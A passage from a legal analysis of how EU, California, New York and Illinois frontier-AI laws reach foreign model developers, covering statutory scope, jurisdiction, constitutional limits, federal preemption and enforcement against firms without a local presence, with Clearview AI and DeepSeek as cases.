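- the address of its principal place of business and of each office in New York;
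- for a private company, everyone who owns at least 5% of it and everyone who did in the past five years, or for a publicly traded one, anyone who owns at least 50%;
- three contacts, the first of whom must answer the state's inquiries.

The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model gets a new owner. The state publishes a list of the developers that have filed, without the contact details.

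A foreign company must list any New York offices on this form but doesn't need to have one, and its contacts can apparently live anywhere. The EU, by contrast, normally requires a local representative. For a foreign private company, the ownership list may be the more sensitive part of the form, particularly if a government is one of its investors.

Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that the state opened its online registration portal on 10 November 2026 and that neither the law nor the state's announcement names any covered company. Developers have to work out for themselves whether they are large frontier developers and whether their models are in New York.

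The Act also requires a new statement "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred", but it doesn't specify who files it if the buyer is a company that has trained nothing. If the example company sold its model outright to such a company, the buyer would not be a frontier developer, because it had neither trained the model nor initiated the training. The seller would still be a frontier developer but would no longer control the model.

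### Illinois

Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It uses essentially the same thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act has no general scope clause, so its main duties are as open-ended as California's. But it copies New York's filing requirement, which applies only to large frontier developers that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model at least partly in Illinois. Read literally, the act would require a foreign developer with no link to Illinois to send the state incident reports, but not to register there.

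Illinois adds a yearly independent audit, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first that any state has required. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large if that is later, a developer must hire an auditor, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The duty to publish a framework also begins in 2028. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and checks whether the developer has complied with the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The law does not limit this duty to developers with a presence in Illinois, so an auditor might have to examine internal records in country A to check compliance with Illinois law.

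### The EU, California and New York compared

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting factor | The provider places the model on the Union market | None in the text; anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to | The model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Compute threshold | About 10^23 FLOP for a general-purpose model (indicative); above 10^25 for presumed systemic risk | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
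| Revenue test | None for coverage | Over $500 million with affiliates, for the fuller set of duties | Same as California, and also for the duty to file |
| Internal use | Disputed | Expressly covered for large frontier developers | Expressly covered for large frontier developers, if the model has a link to New York |
| Place of training | Irrelevant | Irrelevant on the literal text | Training in New York is enough, but not necessary |
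| Applies from | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

### The example company

The example company is well above both the compute and the revenue thresholds, so it is a large frontier developer. California's SB 53 covers it even if it finished the training run before the law came into force, because the definition includes a person who "has trained" a frontier model. The company must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Blocking Californian users wouldn't help the company under the literal text, though it would strengthen the argument for a narrower reading.

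If the company already has a customer in New York, it has to file its disclosure statement by 1 January 2027. If it has no customers there and blocks access from the state, it seems to be outside the Act.

The company could come under New York's RAISE Act without doing anything itself. Suppose the firm in Singapore that licensed the model sells its assistant to shops in Brooklyn. The model is then arguably operating in New York, and the scope clause doesn't specify who must be operating it. Under the EU guidelines, the company could have avoided responsibility by clearly excluding the EU from its licence, but the RAISE Act has no equivalent. The filing duty is narrower, because it applies only if the large frontier developer itself develops, deploys or operates the model in the state. The company could therefore have to publish a framework but not file a disclosure statement, which may not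 be what the legislature intended.

### A Chinese open-weight developer

Suppose a company in Hangzhou with $100 million in revenue and no affiliates trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and publishes the weights for free download. It is a frontier developer but not a large one, so California's law requires a basic transparency report and incident reports, but no framework or internal-use summaries. If a Chinese technology group with $5 billion in revenue later took control of it, the company would become a large frontier developer, even if its own sales hadn't changed.

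SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't exempt open-weight models, and a developer can be covered without charging for its models. Publishing weights is clearly deployment, since it makes the model available for copying and modification. It is less clear whether publishing weights that New Yorkers can download counts as deployment *in New York*. This may not matter much in practice, because the model is operating in the state as soon as a New York firm runs a copy.

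Unlike an API provider, the Hangzhou company can't undo this by closing its New York accounts, so the model remains within the scope clause. The company must report critical safety incidents "pertaining to" its frontier models, and these could include an accident with a copy that someone else runs in Queens. If that person has fine-tuned the copy, it is unclear whether the copy still counts as the company's model.

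### A European developer below the threshold

Suppose a company in Paris has $1 billion in revenue, many customers in San Francisco and an office in Manhattan. Its model has a trillion weights, like the example company's, but is trained on 15 trillion tokens instead of 50 trillion. By the rule of thumb, this takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

The company has no duties under either state's law, despite its many American customers, because it doesn't meet the compute test, and the revenue test applies only to companies that do. In the EU, the same model was trained with nine times the compute that triggers a presumption of systemic risk, so the company has the AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models.

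If the company itself adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, it would have a frontier model and, with its revenue, be a large frontier developer. If it planned the extra training from the beginning, it was arguably a frontier developer from the start of the original run, because the definition depends on how much computing power it "intends to use". If it decided on the extra training a year later, it presumably became one only then. A regulator would need the company's internal plans to tell which was the case.

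### A New York cloud firm

Suppose a cloud firm in Albany downloads the Hangzhou company's weights and sells access to the model. The firm hasn't trained anything, so it isn't a frontier developer in either state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about companies that only use, license, host or build on other developers' models. On the better reading of the definition, fine-tuning the model for customers wouldn't make the firm a frontier developer unless the firm itself used more than 10^26 operations.

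Section 1428(5) of the RAISE Act makes the answer a little less certain, because it allows civil penalties if "any person" develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" in New York without a current disclosure statement. The cloud firm is a person that operates the model. But the Act never defines a large frontier model, and the penalty is for failing to file a statement "as required by this section", which requires one only from large frontier developers, so the firm probably doesn't have to file one. The Hangzhou company doesn't have to either, because it isn't a large frontier developer, but it must still send New York incident reports for the model, even though someone else is running it there.

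## How far may a US state regulate a model trained elsewhere?

Read literally, California's SB 53 covers a company in country A that has never dealt with a Californian, and New York's RAISE Act can cover a company whose model is in New York only because somebody else runs it there. Such a company has four possible defences: the statute doesn't reach it, the state's courts have no power over it, the Constitution forbids the state to regulate it, or federal law overrides the state's. No court seems to have ruled on any of these defences for either law yet, so the best guides are older cases about overtime pay, online shopping and pork sales.

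### The presumption against reaching outside the state

California's courts presume that the Legislature did not mean a statute to govern events outside the state. The presumption does not apply if the Legislature clearly expressed the opposite intention, or if a court can reasonably infer that intention from the statute's language, purpose, subject matter or history.

The Supreme Court of California relied on the presumption in part of *Sullivan v. Oracle Corp* (2011). Oracle, a software company headquartered in California, had not paid overtime to three instructors who lived in Colorado and Arizona and worked in many states. The court held that California's overtime law covered the full days and weeks they had worked in California, but that they could not use the state's unfair competition law to claim overtime for their work in other states. Oracle had decided at its headquarters to treat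 them as exempt from overtime, but that decision alone was not unlawful. The unlawful act was the failure to pay them, and the agreed facts did not show that this had happened in California.

For SB 53, a court would have to ask what the statute makes unlawful and where that happens. Training a large model makes a company a frontier developer under SB 53 but isn't itself unlawful. A company breaks the law by, for example, deploying a new model without publishing a transparency report, or punishing an employee who reports a serious danger. If the example company opens an API account for a customer in San Francisco and publishes no report, the breach has a clear connection to California, even though the training took place in country B. Punishing an engineer in country A has no such connection.

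It is harder to say where a breach of the filing duties occurs. California could argue that a developer that never sends its internal-use summary to the Office of Emergency Services has failed to act in California, wherever it uses the model. A court would probably be wary of this argument, because it would let any legislature avoid the presumption against extraterritoriality by adding a filing requirement to its statute.

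California's best argument for reading SB 53 more broadly is the law's purpose. A catastrophe can spread well beyond the place where a developer works, and a definition based on computing power suggests that the Legislature cared about a model's size rather than its location. The developer can answer that the presumption against extraterritoriality exists for laws written in such general terms. Legislatures can expressly regulate conduct elsewhere, but SB 53 has no provision that does so. By contrast, California's workers' compensation law covers people hired in California and injured in another state, and the Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* notes that Congress amended federal employment discrimination law in 1991 to apply abroad.

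The developer probably has the stronger argument, at least if it has no dealings with California. The Supreme Court of California also said that it would not read a statute in a way that raised serious constitutional questions if the wording reasonably allowed another reading. So a court would probably add a requirement of some link to California, without much guidance on which links count.

None of this would help a Californian developer that trains its models in Texas. It would normally write and publish its framework at its headquarters, so a breach of those duties would take place in California. Oracle's headquarters mattered less because the company had only made a decision there.

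New York's highest court applies the same presumption. In *Global Reinsurance v. Equitas* (2012), it refused to apply the state's antitrust law to an alleged conspiracy in the London reinsurance market, although the New York branch of a German company said the conspiracy had harmed it. The RAISE Act leaves a court less to infer, because its scope clause lists which links to New York count and shows that they may be partial. In borderline cases, a court might still use the presumption, for example to hold that a model isn't "operating" in New York when its developer has dealt with nobody there. But New York's clause is clearly safer from the presumption, since a court can apply it roughly as written.

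### Power over an outside company

A state court can apply a statute to a company only if it also has jurisdiction over that company. Under the Due Process Clause of the US Constitution, a company from elsewhere must have enough contact with the state for a lawsuit there to be fair. If the company is essentially at home in the state, the state's courts can hear any claim against it. Otherwise they have only specific jurisdiction, which covers claims that arise from or relate to the company's contacts with the state.

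The most important recent case for a developer that sells online is *Brandon Briskin v. Shopify, Inc* (2025), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Briskin, a Californian, used his phone to buy athletic wear from a Californian retailer. Shopify, a Canadian company that handles online sales for retailers, allegedly installed tracking cookies on the phone without his consent and used the data to build a profile of him. He sued Shopify and two of its American subsidiaries in California.

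Shopify replied that it did business everywhere and had not singled out California, where only 8% of its merchants were. This was a good defence under earlier Ninth Circuit decisions, which held that a company aimed its conduct at a state only if it focused on that state in particular. The court overruled those decisions because they would let a company do business in all fifty states yet avoid lawsuits in nearly all of them. A company's contacts with a state now need only be its "own choice" rather than random or isolated. Shopify knew from its location data that Briskin's phone was in California.

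Reuters' *Shopify must face data privacy lawsuit in US* (2025) gives the vote as 10 to 1. Thirty states, including California, New York and Illinois, had supported Briskin. The dissenter, Judge Consuelo Callahan, thought Shopify had not aimed its conduct at California. *Ninth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Internet Personal Jurisdiction Law* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, strongly criticizes the ruling.

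If the example company sells API access in San Francisco, it is in much the same position as Shopify. It chose to open the account, and it bills the customer every month. California's attorney general could probably sue it in California for failing to publish a transparency report on the model it sells. A suit there over its second model, which only engineers in country A use, would be much harder to bring, because the claim would not obviously arise from or relate to the sale of the first model. A California court might therefore have no power to hear it, even if SB 53 covers the second model.

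Jurisdiction is less certain when sales go through another company. If the firm in Singapore sells its assistant to shops in San Francisco, the example company has chosen to license its model but may not know where it went. In an earlier case about online sales, the Ninth Circuit made jurisdiction depend on the seller having some control over where its products ended up. Selling through an intermediary may not protect the company, though. According to Chiem (2026), in *Justices Won't Hear Audi, VW Bid To Limit Calif. Jurisdiction*, the Supreme Court refused in January 2026 to hear Audi and Volkswagen's attempts to limit jurisdiction over foreign manufacturers that sell through an American distributor. The refusal is not a ruling on the question, but it leaves the lower courts free to continue asserting jurisdiction.

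The Hangzhou company that publishes open weights has a better defence than either. The Ninth Circuit still requires "something more" than a website that people in a state can open. A free download brings in no money and requires no continuing relationship with the user. But the company can probably see from its server logs that Californians are downloading the model, and it may hope to sell them other services. A court could easily rule either way.

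Even when a defendant has sufficient contacts with a state, the court must consider whether hearing the case would be reasonable. One factor is conflict with the sovereignty of the defendant's home country. Shopify did not claim that the lawsuit would create any conflict with Canada. A developer might be able to claim one if its own government had forbidden it to give foreign officials information about its security.

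*Briskin* binds only the federal courts of the Ninth Circuit. *Beyond Borders* (Farrugia, 2025), a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business group, found that no other federal appeals court had formally adopted it by August 2025. New York is in a different circuit, and its statute lists the kinds of contact that give its courts power over outsiders, whereas California lets its courts go as far as the Constitution allows. A foreign developer is therefore probably easier to sue in California's courts. But New York's scope clause fits the constitutional limits better than SB 53's. A developer that deploys a model to a customer in New York has usually made the kind of contact a court needs, while SB 53's text covers companies over which no Californian court would have jurisdiction.

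### From pork to models

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations and among the states. The Supreme Court has inferred from this that states may not pass certain laws, even when Congress has done nothing. This rule, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, mainly prevents a state from favouring its own businesses over those from elsewhere.

For a long time, the dormant Commerce Clause seemed to restrict states more than it does. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a Connecticut law that made out-of-state beer merchants affirm that they charged no more in Connecticut than in neighbouring states. The Court criticised laws with the "practical effect" of controlling commerce wholly outside the state. If that phrase were a general rule, SB 53 would be at serious risk of being struck down, because a duty to assess a model's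 risks affects how a developer works wherever it is.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that reading of *Healy* in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). In 2018 California's voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the in-state sale of whole pork from pigs whose mothers lived in stalls too small to turn around in. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost would fall on farmers elsewhere. They estimated that complying would raise farm production costs by 9.2%. They admitted that the law treated Californian farmers the same, but argued that a state could not control farming in other states.

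All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it controls conduct elsewhere. The court explained that *Healy* and two similar cases concerned laws that tied prices in one state to prices in another and so took away out-of-state sellers' competitive advantage. Many ordinary state laws, from income taxes to environmental rules, influence what people do in other states.

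The farmers also relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which allows a court to strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. They lost on this too, but the majority disagreed about why. Three justices thought that a court cannot weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral and health concerns. Four thought that the farmers had not alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce, only a burden on some producers' preferred way of farming. Justices Gorsuch and Thomas held both views. Six of the nine justices thought courts could generally weigh such burdens against such benefits, so the *Pike* test survives.

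If California banned the sale of any model whose developer had not tested it for dangerous abilities during training, the ban would closely resemble Proposition 12. Both rules concern how a company made a product elsewhere, apply because the company sells the product in California, and treat Californian producers the same way. The safety of Californians might be an easier interest to defend than the welfare of pigs in other states. The farmers who challenged Proposition 12 conceded that states may often act against poorly understood health risks from goods sold within their borders.

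The developer has a stronger argument than the pig farmer in one respect, because a farmer could give more space only to the pigs whose meat was going to California, while a developer normally serves the same weights everywhere. A rule about training would therefore govern the model in every market unless the developer left California or trained a second model. That burden is real, but it probably wouldn't be enough to invalidate the rule. In the view of four justices in *Ross*, the dormant Commerce Clause doesn't protect any particular way of doing business. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also require much less than Proposition 12 did, mostly documents and reports. For a company with more than $500 million in revenue, the costs of complying are unlikely to be clearly excessive compared with a lower risk of mass casualties.

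A developer might have a stronger case if it compared its model to interstate transport. The Supreme Court has sometimes struck down even-handed state rules on the length of trains or the mudflaps of trucks, because conflicting rules would hold up traffic between states. It distinguished Proposition 12 from these rules by remarking that "Pigs are not trucks or trains." A model that serves every state at once over the internet is arguably closer to interstate transport than pork is. But a developer can send different reports to California and New York, whereas a train can't change its length at the border. New York also copied most of its definitions and duties from California, which makes a conflict between the two states' laws less likely.

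### Duties that do not depend on a sale

The analogy with pork fails when a duty doesn't depend on a sale. The U.S. Supreme Court pointed out that Proposition 12 covers only products that companies choose to sell in California, so a farmer could avoid it by leaving that market. Under the literal text of SB 53, the example company would still have its duties if it left the California market, including those for its internal model.

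The farmers had also cited *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), in which four justices would not enforce an Illinois securities law because it directly regulated transactions wholly outside the state between people with no connection to it. The majority in *Ross* did not overrule *MITE*, but said the farmers' case was different because they were selling in California. A developer with no Californian customers, staff or computers could argue that *MITE* applies to it.

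California's best reply is that a model can endanger Californians even if it is never offered there. *Ross* repeats an old principle that a state may punish acts committed outside it that are intended to produce, and do produce, harmful effects within it. This resembles the effects principle in international law. It would support a Californian claim against a developer whose escaped model shut down a hospital in Fresno. It gives much less support to a duty to file quarterly paperwork about a model that has harmed nobody, and most of SB 53's duties are of that kind.

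The dormant Commerce Clause may not be the right basis for the developer's objection. Some scholars think *MITE* was really about the territorial limits on each state's power, which the Supreme Court also derives from due process and the equal status of the states. The example company would escape SB 53 on either basis. A court would most likely avoid the constitutional question by reading SB 53 narrowly.

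New York's clause is much safer here, because it covers only models with some connection to New York. The clause is weakest where the developer did not make that connection. If a stranger in Queens downloads the Hangzhou company's model, New York can't easily argue that the company chose to sell there.

Unlike California's law, New York's openly favours local universities in its exemption for academic research, which is the kind of discrimination the dormant Commerce Clause most clearly forbids. A Massachusetts university that trained a frontier model could fairly object, though a court could extend the exemption to all universities without striking down the rest of the law.

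### Federal displacement

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 requiring the Attorney General to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The Justice Department set it up in January 2026. The order lists unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce and conflict with existing federal rules among the possible grounds for a challenge.

The order can't override a state law by itself. Under the Constitution, federal statutes, treaties and valid federal regulations override state law, and a president's instruction to government lawyers is none of these. The task force has to persuade a judge, and since *Ross* its argument about interstate commerce has been harder to win. It would have a reasonable case against SB 53 as applied to a company with no link to California, but a much weaker one against either law as applied to a company that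 sells in the state that passed it. To argue that a state law conflicts with federal law, the task force would also need to point to a federal rule, and as of early December 2026 Congress had not passed a statute on frontier model safety.

A foreign developer may have a better argument based on foreign policy. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers doing business in the state disclose policies they or their affiliates had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. The law only required disclosure, but it interfered with agreements the President had made with European governments about Holocaust-era claims. If the United States made an agreement with country A on how to supervise frontier models, a Californian demand for reports about a model in country A might fail for the same reason. A general federal preference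 for light AI regulation would probably not be enough. SB 53 is again more exposed to this argument than the RAISE Act, because its text covers models that never enter the United States.

Congress could settle most of this, and nobody in *Ross* doubted its power to. The judges suggested that the farmers go to Congress if they wanted one rule for the whole country. Opponents of state AI laws likewise argue that developers serve a national market and that Congress should set its rules. The states can answer that they are filling a gap Congress has left, and that a ban on state laws without a federal replacement would leave no government setting the rules.

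Several proposals have tried to override state AI laws. Republican lawmakers were circulating language to do so again in November 2025 (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft House bill that would set federal rules in their place. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

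*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that goes further in both regulating AI companies and limiting the states. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, and any bill not passed by the end of this Congress on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

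The House draft's wording could matter a great deal for the scope clauses. SB 53 applies to companies because they train models, so it appears to target development. New York could argue that its transparency report targets deployment and should survive. That argument has some force, but New York uses the same definition of a frontier developer, and a court might well conclude that a law targets development if it applies only to companies that train very large models. A rule covering anyone who sells a model in the state, whoever trained it, would have a better chance of surviving. Even that rule might not survive the Senate draft if the draft's ban on state AI laws is as broad as the report suggests.

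## How can a regulator enforce its rules against a developer with no local presence?

A law may clearly cover the example company and survive every court challenge, but the company still has no office or staff in the European Union or the United States. To enforce the law, a regulator there depends on the company's wish to keep selling, or on other firms the company needs to make sales.

### What the Commission can do

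The European Commission's formal powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026. They apply wherever the provider has its headquarters, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes. The Commission would rather talk first. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with providers a "first tool of choice", and reserves the formal powers for cases where discussions are not enough. If discussions with the example company failed, the Commission could take these steps:

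1. *Request documents.* Article 91 covers the documentation that the Act already requires and anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. The request must set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may answer for the company, but the company remains responsible for what they send.
2. *Evaluate the model.* Under Article 92, the AI Office may do this if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, for example after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work.
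3. *Request measures.* Under Article 93, the Commission may ask the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. *Impose a fine.* Article 101 allows this if the provider, intentionally or negligently, broke the Act's rules, ignored a request for information or measures, or refused access for an evaluation.

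The Commission doesn't have to go through all four. It could fine the company just for leaving a request for documents unanswered.

The first three steps work only if the company cooperates. These articles include no power to search premises, and a search in country A would be unlawful anyway without that country's consent. Evaluation partly avoids the problem, since an expert in Brussels can test a model through an API. But under the procedural rules the European Commission adopted in July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can also include the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, up to the level the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Some developers might find such access harder to accept than a fine, and their home governments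 might forbid it.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures from a provider, and ignoring a request is a ground for a fine. The implementing regulation goes further by allowing the Commission to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do so if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and it finds an apparent infringement. A provider could challenge such an order because the Act authorises the Commission to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine, and it is not obvious that this includes creating a power to issue orders. The Commission could reply that a temporary order is milder than the withdrawal it can already request. That is a reasonable policy argument, but it doesn't identify a legal basis for the order.

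(Periodic penalty payments, which grow until a company complies, have a similar problem. Article 101 mentions them when it explains how to set the amount, but the only power it actually grants is the power to fine.)

### How large the penalties are

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the example company, which has $2 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum is $60 million, or a little over €50 million. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For the Hangzhou company, which has $100 million in revenue, that maximum is about a sixth of a year's revenue. The Commission must keep any fine proportionate, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

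Because fines are based on worldwide turnover, they can exceed what a company earns in Europe. If the example company made 1% of its revenue there, or $20 million a year, the maximum fine would equal three years of its European sales. A company with a large European business would take such a fine seriously, but one with a small business there might not pay it.

The American penalties are much smaller. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These limits don't rise with revenue. In either state, a first violation would cost the example company at most 0.05% of its yearly revenue, a sixtieth of the EU maximum, though penalties for several violations could add up. SB 53's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers,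 so the Hangzhou company faces no fine under it for failing to publish its transparency report.

SB 53 also provides no power like the Commission's to have a model withdrawn. New York's closest equivalent is its ban on operating without a disclosure statement.

Collecting a fine is a separate problem, because courts in most countries refuse to enforce another state's penalties unless a treaty or statute requires it. Long time limits may help the Commission a little. It has five years to impose a fine and another five to collect it once the decision is final. Any official step to enforce payment restarts the second period. If the example company ignored a fine that became final in 2027, the Commission could still enforce it when the company opened a Paris office in 2031.

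### The authorised representative

The AI Act tries to give the Commission somebody local to deal with. Before a provider from outside the EU places a model on the market there, it must appoint, by written mandate, an authorised representative established in the Union (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). The representative has to check that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation and met its other duties. It then keeps a copy for ten years after the model reaches the market, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.54*, and gives the AI Office information on request. According to Steptoe's *Obligations for Authorized Representatives of General-Purpose AI models* (2024), the authorities may address the representative as well as the provider, or instead of it.

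Either the provider or its representative can supply information under Articles 91 and 92, but Article 101 allows fines only against providers. If a small firm in Dublin represented the example company, the Commission apparently couldn't collect the $60 million from the firm. The Commission could still get the technical documentation from the firm's files, which would be useful if the company had stopped responding.

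Article 54 also requires the representative to resign if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, and to tell the AI Office why. That gives the AI Office a warning from someone who has seen the documents, but it also removes the provider's only contact in the Union when the AI Office needs one.

Article 54(6) exempts providers of open-source models from appointing a representative unless the model presents systemic risk. The Hangzhou company's model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, 20 times the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, so the company would need a representative even though it gives the weights away.

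The AI Act has no importers or distributors for models, so if the example company stops cooperating, nobody in the Union takes over its duties. A cloud firm in Frankfurt that resells access to the company's model has no importer's duty to check whether the model complies, and the Commission can address its Article 93 requests only to the model's provider. A firm in Lyon that builds an assistant on the model normally has no duties for the model's training or systemic risks.

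### Fines that nobody has collected

Data-protection law has the same weakness, and European regulators have been trying for years to enforce it against Clearview AI. The New York company has collected billions of photos from the internet in a face-recognition database, which it markets mainly to police.

On 16 May 2024, the Dutch data-protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million for violations that included processing biometric data without a legal basis. The Library of Congress' *Netherlands* (2024) describes four accompanying orders that effectively require the company to end its current operations in the EU. The authority also treated Clearview's failure to appoint a representative in the Union as a violation, according to *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*, a notice from the EU's data-protection board (EDPB). The case shows that requiring a representative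 does little against a company that has decided to ignore the law.

Clearview replied that it isn't subject to the GDPR because it has no place of business and no customers in the EU, according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024). Its chief legal officer called the decision unenforceable. The company didn't file an objection, and the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that, in the authority's view, it therefore cannot appeal. An August 2025 update to Werner's *Dutch DPA Fines Clearview AI €30.5 Million for Illegal Data Collection* (2024) reports that Clearview still hadn't paid by mid-2025, and that a further €5.1 million penalty for disobeying the orders was accruing.

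Regulators in France, Greece and Italy have also fined Clearview. PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* puts the European total at about €100 million. The CADE Project's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* reports that Clearview has paid none of the fines and has not contested most of the decisions.

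The exception is Britain, where Clearview went to court over a £7.5 million fine. It won at first, in 2023, but in October 2025 a tribunal ruled that UK data-protection law covers the company, as CryptoRank reported. The dispute over the fine continued, and the UK regulator still hasn't collected any money.

Clearview behaved differently at home. In June 2024 it settled a group of American privacy lawsuits in Illinois, in a deal that lawyers thought could be worth more than $50 million. The lawsuits were private claims rather than fines, so the comparison isn't exact, but one would expect Clearview to settle in the United States because its assets are there.

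European authorities and campaigners have also targeted Clearview's managers and the companies that work with it. The Dutch authority warned those companies that they could face "hefty fines", according to AFP's *Facial recognition firm Clearview fined €30.5 million* (2024). It also wanted to hold the chief executive personally liable, according to Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. The possible penalties include jail, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). A manager who wants to travel to Europe has more to lose than a company with nothing there, but Article 101 of the AI Act contains no such penalty for a provider's managers.

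Clearview is close to the worst case for a regulator. It says it doesn't sell in the EU, so it would lose very little if regulators barred it from the European market. The example company sells in Lyon and presumably wants to continue, so it would have more to lose.

### DeepSeek and the app stores

The Chinese developer DeepSeek had European users to lose. Italy's data-protection authority acted first, ordering DeepSeek on 30 January 2025 to stop processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek had told the authority that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. By the time of the order, the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores in Italy.

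The Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) objected that DeepSeek was unlawfully sending users' data to China. DeepSeek had no establishment in the EU, but it offered its app in German through the German app stores, which was enough for the GDPR to apply. On 6 May 2025 the commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked the company to stop the transfers, make them lawful or remove the app from those stores. DeepSeek refused. According to a report carried by The Edge Singapore, Kamp could have fined the company but decided against it because she couldn't have enforced the fine in China.

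The EU's Digital Services Act lets anyone report illegal content to an online platform, which must then decide what to do about it. On 27 June 2025, Berlin Data Protection Commissioner Kamp used this process to report the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google, and both refused to block it. Her annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, announces a complaint against the refusals and mentions a dispute-settlement procedure as a possible next step.

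The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that this approach makes Apple and Google judge complicated data-protection disputes on the basis of notices that don't bind them, so the same app could be illegal in one EU country and acceptable in another. This is a good objection to the Berlin notice, which asked them to decide whether DeepSeek's safeguards for data in China were adequate. It would be weaker if the Commission had already decided that a model breached the AI Act, because the app stores would have much less to judge.

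### Which means of pressure work best

Local assets are the most reliable means of enforcement, as Clearview's behaviour in the two continents suggests. Even the example company has some in the EU. If its customer in Lyon pays a month in arrears, the unpaid bill is a debt owed to the company, and national courts can generally order the customer to pay that money to someone else. But the amounts may be small compared with $60 million, and the company could avoid being owed money by billing in advance.

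A regulator can also put pressure on the developer's customers, who are inside the territory and have assets of their own. The Dutch warning about Clearview was credible because an organisation that uses Clearview on Dutch residents may itself be breaking data-protection law. The AI Act gives the Commission less leverage over customers, because a business doesn't breach the rules for model providers merely by using a model from a provider that has breached them. Still, firms that build AI systems need the developer's documentation, and a bank would probably hesitate to rely on a model that the Commission wanted withdrawn.

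App stores give a regulator a useful way to act against a consumer chatbot. Apple and Google run their European stores through companies in the EU, and if both remove an app, most new downloads in a country can stop. The Berlin case shows that they may refuse to remove it. Removal also leaves the website open and doesn't affect business customers who use the API.

A cloud host could hurt the developer more than an app store could by cutting it off, because a model can't run without servers. But the example company's servers are in country B and serve customers everywhere, so by ordering them switched off, European regulators would be trying to control access worldwide. Articles 91 to 93 give the Commission no power over a host that isn't the model's provider. A host with a large European business might give in to informal pressure, but that is a poor substitute for a legal power.

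Payment companies probably come last. They could refuse to process European card payments to the developer, but the AI Act's rules for models don't require them to. A refusal wouldn't affect a free chatbot, and a large customer could send a bank transfer abroad instead. The order of the last two is partly guesswork, since neither the Clearview fines nor the DeepSeek notices tested them.

### Weights that people have already downloaded

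These pressures work mainly because users rely on the developer, or a company that works with it, for a continuing service. Someone in Lyon who has downloaded the Hangzhou company's weights needs nothing more from it. Seizing the company's assets would punish the company but leave the downloaded copy where it is. Downloaders aren't customers, and the regulator may not know who they are. An app store can remove the developer's own chatbot, but not a model on a private server. A cloud firm can delete copies from its machines if it knows about them, but a user with enough hardware doesn't need a cloud firm. Blocking payments to the developer would not stop people from downloading a free model.

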